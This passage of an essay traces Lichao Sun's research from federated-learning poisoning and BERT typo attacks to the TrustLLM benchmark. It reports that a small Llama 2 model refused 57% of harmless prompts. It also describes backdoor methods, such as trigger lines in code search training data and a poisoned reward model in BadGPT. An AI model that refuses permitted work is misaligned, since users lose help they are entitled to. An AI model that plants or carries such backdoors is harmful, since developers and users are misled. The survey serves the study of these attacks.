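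These tests put LDP-FL under difficult conditions. Averaging over 20 participants instead of 100 cancels much less of the noise. Wang and colleagues also found that training worked at ε = 0.674 and collapsed at 0.673, so their MNIST setting of 0.75 left little margin. Two of 20 institutions could plausibly be dishonest, which would give an attacker 10% of the participants, but that share is far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones.

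Multi-Krum helped a lot on the easier datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where attackers needed 20% to 25% of the participants to do serious damage, even when they could intercept every honest report and tailor their own to avoid rejection. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, they needed only about 5%. But Wang and colleagues applied Multi-Krum to whole reports, so they apparently left out the shuffling. The protection they measured would not be available in LDP-FL as Sun and colleagues designed it.

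### Whether privacy noise can stop an attack

Other researchers have found that privacy noise protects against poisoning. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, trained a model to read handwritten digits with 2,400 participants, 24 of them in each round. One of the 24 tried to plant a backdoor that made the model read any digit with a white pixel in one corner as a zero. Without a defense, the backdoor worked on 88% of the altered images. When all participants limited the size of their training steps and added noise to them, at ε = 3, it worked on 10%.

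The protection reduced accuracy from about 90% to between 62% and 69% (the paper gives both figures). Norm bounding with a strict limit reduced the backdoor's success rate to 7% and left accuracy at around 90%, but it provides no privacy. Norm bounding looks like the better choice for someone who only wants to stop backdoors.

A more serious problem is that the attacker in this test added the noise too. Participants add the noise on their own devices, so an attacker who controls a device can skip it. When Naseri and colleagues let attackers skip the noise, the backdoor worked better than it did with no privacy noise, probably because only the honest updates had noise added.

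Han, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Understanding the Interplay between Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, found that adding more noise for privacy made the trained model more resistant to evasion attacks at first, but less resistant beyond a certain point. Their participants all added the noise honestly, so the result does not show how the noise affects poisoning.

Attackers can also exploit local differential privacy outside federated learning. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Data Streams*, note that fake users who send crafted reports can easily disrupt such systems. *Devil's Hand* (2025) applies the idea to graph learning, where the fake users also link themselves to real ones. The CSAuthors page *Lichao Sun* lists this paper among his publications, but this is another mix-up of names, as its author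 is Li Sun of North China Electric Power University.

An attacker can't skip the noise if the server adds it. When Naseri and colleagues tested this version, the backdoor worked on 6% of the altered images and accuracy was 78%, both better than when participants added the noise. But participants then have to trust the server with their true updates, which local differential privacy was meant to avoid.

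## What carried over into the work on language models

In *TrustLLM* (2024), Sun, Huang and colleagues tested 16 language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on more than 30 datasets. They derived eight dimensions of trustworthiness from a review of 500 papers. They tested the models on six (truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics) and only discussed transparency and accountability, which are harder to benchmark. The models are now old, and their scores are mostly of historical interest. The test design is more useful for comparing *TrustLLM* with Sun's earlier work.

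Sun and his co-authors do not make that comparison. In TrustLLM's introduction, they say they drew on several fields, including cybersecurity, but do not mention his work on graphs or federated learning. Any continuity is therefore an inference from the papers.

### The search for harmful typos in Adv-BERT

Of Sun's early papers, *Adv-BERT* is the closest to TrustLLM's robustness tests. Sun and six co-authors tested how well BERT handles typos, using a version that labels sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. For each word, they calculated how strongly a small change would affect the model's error. They picked the most sensitive word, tried typos a person might make in it, such as hitting a neighboring key or leaving out a letter, and kept the most damaging one. They repeated this until the label changed or they reached a set number of typos. For comparison, they also put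 typos in random words and in the least sensitive ones.

| Typos allowed (K) | Most sensitive words | Random words | Least sensitive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, they give 70.3% instead of 69.0% for one typo in the most sensitive word.)

This is essentially the worst-case formula from the graph survey, with typos in place of links and K as the limit. The search wasn't very thorough. After about seven typos it did no further damage, because it kept returning to words it had already misspelled. Ten typos in random words did more harm than ten in the most sensitive ones. BERT's true worst case was therefore lower than the 53.0% in the table.

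Sun and his co-authors presented these typos as natural mistakes, in contrast to malicious attacks. The individual typos are natural enough, but their placement is not, because people don't choose to mistype the word where a typo will do the most damage. One typo in a random word lowered accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 24 for one in the most sensitive word. Even 7 is probably too high for ordinary typing, since the search apparently tried several typos in each random word and stopped if one changed the label. That would also explain how accuracy could fall below 50%, the level of guessing.

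They also tested whether people would notice the changes, a test that is hardly possible with a large graph. Ten people looked at 100 sentences for three seconds each. With five typos per sentence, they spotted a mistake in about 19 sentences when the typos were in sensitive words and about 41 when they were in insensitive ones. The insensitive words were often common ones like "the" and "it", where a typo stands out.

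BERT's vulnerability probably comes partly from the way it splits unfamiliar words into pieces. The typo "inspird" for "inspire" becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd", which have little to do with the original word. Two older kinds of model lost only about 6 points to a single typo. But Sun and his co-authors had chosen those typos to hurt BERT's performance and then reused them on the other models, so the comparison favors the older models, just as reused attacks had favored the graph defenses.

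The same weakness appeared in other experiments. BERT's performance dropped by more than 30% on the misspelled test sets in *CharBERT* (2020). When Sun and his co-authors put one typo in the most sensitive word of each question in a reading test, BERT's share of exactly correct answers fell from 80.4% to 23.6%.

### Fixed noise in TrustLLM

Like the earlier work, TrustLLM examines natural mistakes. Its first group of robustness tests uses two datasets to test "natural noise". AdvGLUE, which already existed, contains altered versions of standard classification questions with known answers. AdvInstruction, created by the TrustLLM team, contains altered instructions for open-ended tasks. A second group tests whether a model recognizes unfamiliar inputs and how well it performs on them.

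What disappeared is the search. For a set of inputs xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, the two approaches measure different things:

worst case: Σᵢ max over x̃ in Φ(xᵢ) of L(f(x̃), yᵢ)

fixed test: Σᵢ L(f(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ)

Φ(xᵢ) is the set of altered versions of xᵢ that the limit allows, and L is again the loss of the model f. In the worst case, the attacker picks the altered input x̃ after looking at f, while the fixed test gives every model the same x̃ᵢ, chosen beforehand.

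AdvGLUE's questions come from a search for harmful changes, but its creators ran that search in 2021 against older models, including BERT, rather than the models later tested. GPT-4 did better on AdvGLUE than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but remained vulnerable to newly generated attacks.

A fixed test has practical advantages. The method in Adv-BERT requires access to a model's weights, which OpenAI has not released for GPT-4, and 16 models are easier to compare if they all answer the same questions. But attacks that need only a model's answers also exist, and Sun's graph survey had described those as the most dangerous kind. A good robustness score in TrustLLM means that a model copes with a particular collection of errors. It is much weaker evidence about how the model would hold up against somebody trying to break it. (TrustLLM does include deliberate attempts to obtain harmful answers,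 but it counts those under safety.)

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 model were comparatively resistant to altered inputs. Robustness varied a lot between models, especially on open-ended tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

### Poisoned code search

Sun's work on poisoning moved toward language models before TrustLLM. In *You See What I Want You to See* (2022), Wan, Zhang and six colleagues, with Sun as last author, planted backdoors in code search models, which find code that matches a description in ordinary English. These models turn the description and each piece of code into lists of numbers, then rank the code by how close its numbers are to the description's. Developers usually train them on public code from sites such as GitHub, where anyone can upload files.

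The attacker chooses a common search word, such as "file", and adds training examples in which code described with that word also contains a trigger, a few lines that do nothing. The model learns to associate the trigger with the word. If the attacker then puts the trigger in flawed code, such as code that opens a file and never closes it, the model ranks that code higher in searches containing "file".

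Wan and colleagues ran the attack on a dataset of about 457,000 pairs of Python code and descriptions. It raised code that started halfway down the ranking, at 50%, to 4.4%, which is near the top.

| Model | Average position, "file" | Reached top five, "file" | Average position, "data" | Reached top five, "data" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN (an older design) | 4.4% | 73.0% | 5.6% | 55.3% |
| Transformer | 7.9% | 5.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
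| CodeBERT | 29.1% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

Wan and colleagues describe CodeBERT as relatively robust and attribute this to its pre-training on a large amount of code. That description seems right for the top five results, but less so for the average position, which depended heavily on the search word. They also tried a defense that removes training examples whose internal representations look unusual, but it did not work well against their attack.

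The figures in the table are for a powerful attacker, who could put the trigger in every training example whose description contained the search word. For "file", that was about 6% of all the training data. Someone who can only upload new files would struggle to reach that share. With the trigger in a quarter of the "file" examples, the flawed code's average position in the BiRNN's results was still 14.0%, but it reached the top five in only 0.3% of searches.

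Later research suggests an attacker may need far fewer examples. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, 20 poisoned examples out of 454,451 were enough to plant a backdoor. Those models describe code instead of searching for it, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the finding undermines the common assumption that an attacker must control some minimum percentage of the training data, because the absolute number of poisoned examples also matters.

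*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the training stage in which a language model learns from human preferences. Shi, Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in the reward model, which scores the language model's answers during this stage, and the backdoor carried over to a small language model trained on movie reviews.

Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) extended tests of federated poisoning to language models in *FedSecurity*. One of ten participants was malicious in the test on BERT, and one of seven in the test on Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The Multi-Krum defense limited the damage in both cases, but the researchers warn that nearly all existing defenses lower accuracy even without an attack.

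### Why TrustLLM leaves poisoning out

TrustLLM has no poisoning test among its robustness or safety tests. A benchmark of finished models is poorly suited to one, because the people running it wouldn't know a backdoor's trigger. An ordinary benchmark would probably also have missed most of the backdoors in the code search study, because they barely changed the models' scores. On a standard measure of search quality where 1 is perfect, CodeBERT's score fell from 0.929 to 0.918 after poisoning, and the Transformer's from 0.578 to 0.577. The BiRNN's score fell more noticeably, from 0.191 to 0.164, but it didn't fall with a different trigger.

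Sun continued to work on poisoning in separate papers. The CSAuthors page *Lichao Sun* lists several from 2025, including *Merge Hijacking*, on backdoors in language models that are merged into one, and *Poisoned-MRAG*, on systems that look up information before answering.

### Measured leakage instead of a guarantee

The treatment of privacy changed the most. In LDP-FL, Sun and colleagues tried to limit mathematically how much a server could learn from a participant's report, whatever method the server used. TrustLLM instead tests what a finished model reveals when questioned.

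Some of these questions test privacy awareness, such as whether a model will help with a request that violates someone's privacy. Others test leakage, using the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt company's correspondence that developers have often included in training data. The researchers measure how often a model refuses to answer and how often it discloses the correct information, both as a share of all questions and as a share of those it answers. If a model gets 100 questions about people's email addresses, refuses 80 and gives the right address for 5 of the other 20, its refusal rate is 80%, its total disclosure is 5% and its conditional disclosure is 25%.

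The 25% is worth reporting separately because a refusal does not remove an address from the model, and a differently worded question might still bring it out. A guarantee of differential privacy, by contrast, holds however the question is worded. TrustLLM's awareness tests show how much wording can matter. In one test, three of the 16 models tied for first place, but ten tied for first when the researchers added a reminder to follow privacy rules.

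A high refusal rate can also come from general caution. Huang, Sun and colleagues found in *Position*, the conference version of TrustLLM, that the smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of a set of harmless prompts. Such a model could do well on refusals in a privacy test without being any better at recognizing private information.

The models showed some awareness of privacy norms, but they differed widely in how they handled private information, and some leaked details from the Enron emails. Such results give a rough lower limit on leakage, whereas the ε of differential privacy is an upper limit. A model that reveals five addresses may reveal more if someone asks in another way, but it may also have guessed some of them without having memorized them, because many Enron addresses simply combine a first and last name. LDP-FL is meant to protect the participants in training, while TrustLLM tests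 whether users of the finished model can learn about people who appear in its training data.

Still, TrustLLM's approach has an advantage, because the researchers could apply it to commercial models without knowing anything about how the developers had trained them. A leakage test is less ambitious than the guarantee sought in LDP-FL, but it measures leakage in models people use.

### What later benchmarks changed

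*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), a report Sun wrote with many co-authors, evaluates language models on the same six dimensions that TrustLLM tested. It also covers models that generate or interpret images. A related toolkit, TrustEval, creates new test cases instead of relying on a fixed set.

New test cases help with a weakness that other researchers have pointed out. *TrustLDM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for diffusion-based language models, describes TrustLLM as the most extensive evaluation so far. But it criticizes TrustLLM and similar benchmarks for their static questions, which can leak into training data and make leaderboards easy to manipulate. A model can't have memorized questions that didn't exist during its training. But new questions don't restore the worst-case search of Adv-BERT, because a new question isn't necessarily the one most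 likely to make a particular model fail.

### How much of the pattern is specific to Sun

There is some evidence of continuity in people and themes. Sun is one of TrustLLM's two lead authors and one of its two corresponding authors. Philip Yu and Caiming Xiong worked on both Adv-BERT and TrustLLM, and Xun Chen worked on both LDP-FL and TrustLLM. In 2020, Sun and his Adv-BERT co-authors already hoped that their results would help in "building more trustworthy machine intelligence", and both Adv-BERT and TrustLLM deal with natural noise. The graph survey ended with a call for a common benchmark, and TrustLLM and FedSecurity are both benchmarks.

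But the first version of TrustLLM has 67 authors, so a few familiar names are not surprising. The author list also doesn't show who designed the robustness and privacy tests. Sun's role in the poisoning papers is unclear too. The code search study and BadGPT each had a first author at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, and these first authors may have contributed more to the choice of subject than Sun did.

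Robustness and privacy were also obvious subjects for any such benchmark by 2024. TrustLLM's introduction mentions that Meta already based its approach to responsible AI on five principles that included both. Sun's own first such benchmark, *TrustGPT* (2023), covered toxicity, bias and whether models follow human values, but did not test robustness or privacy. If TrustLLM had grown directly out of his security research, *TrustGPT* would probably have tested both.

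Other security researchers also moved into work on language models. Lingjuan Lyu, who led the federated learning survey, published a method for federated training of large language models in 2024 and an attack on Byzantine defenses in 2025, according to Sony AI's page *Lingjuan Lyu*. UMass Lowell (2025) announced a doctoral dissertation that covers attacks and defenses in both federated learning and language models. Similarities between Sun's early and later papers may also be a result of selection. Sun has published many papers, including work on medical images, reinforcement learning and robots, so someone looking for an early paper that resembles a later one has a good chance of finding it.

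The shift across the field probably explains most of the change in subject. Adv-BERT is the best evidence that something more specific carried over, because Sun was its first author and its subject, natural mistakes, reappears in TrustLLM. But this evidence is limited, because other researchers had already created one of TrustLLM's two datasets for natural noise.
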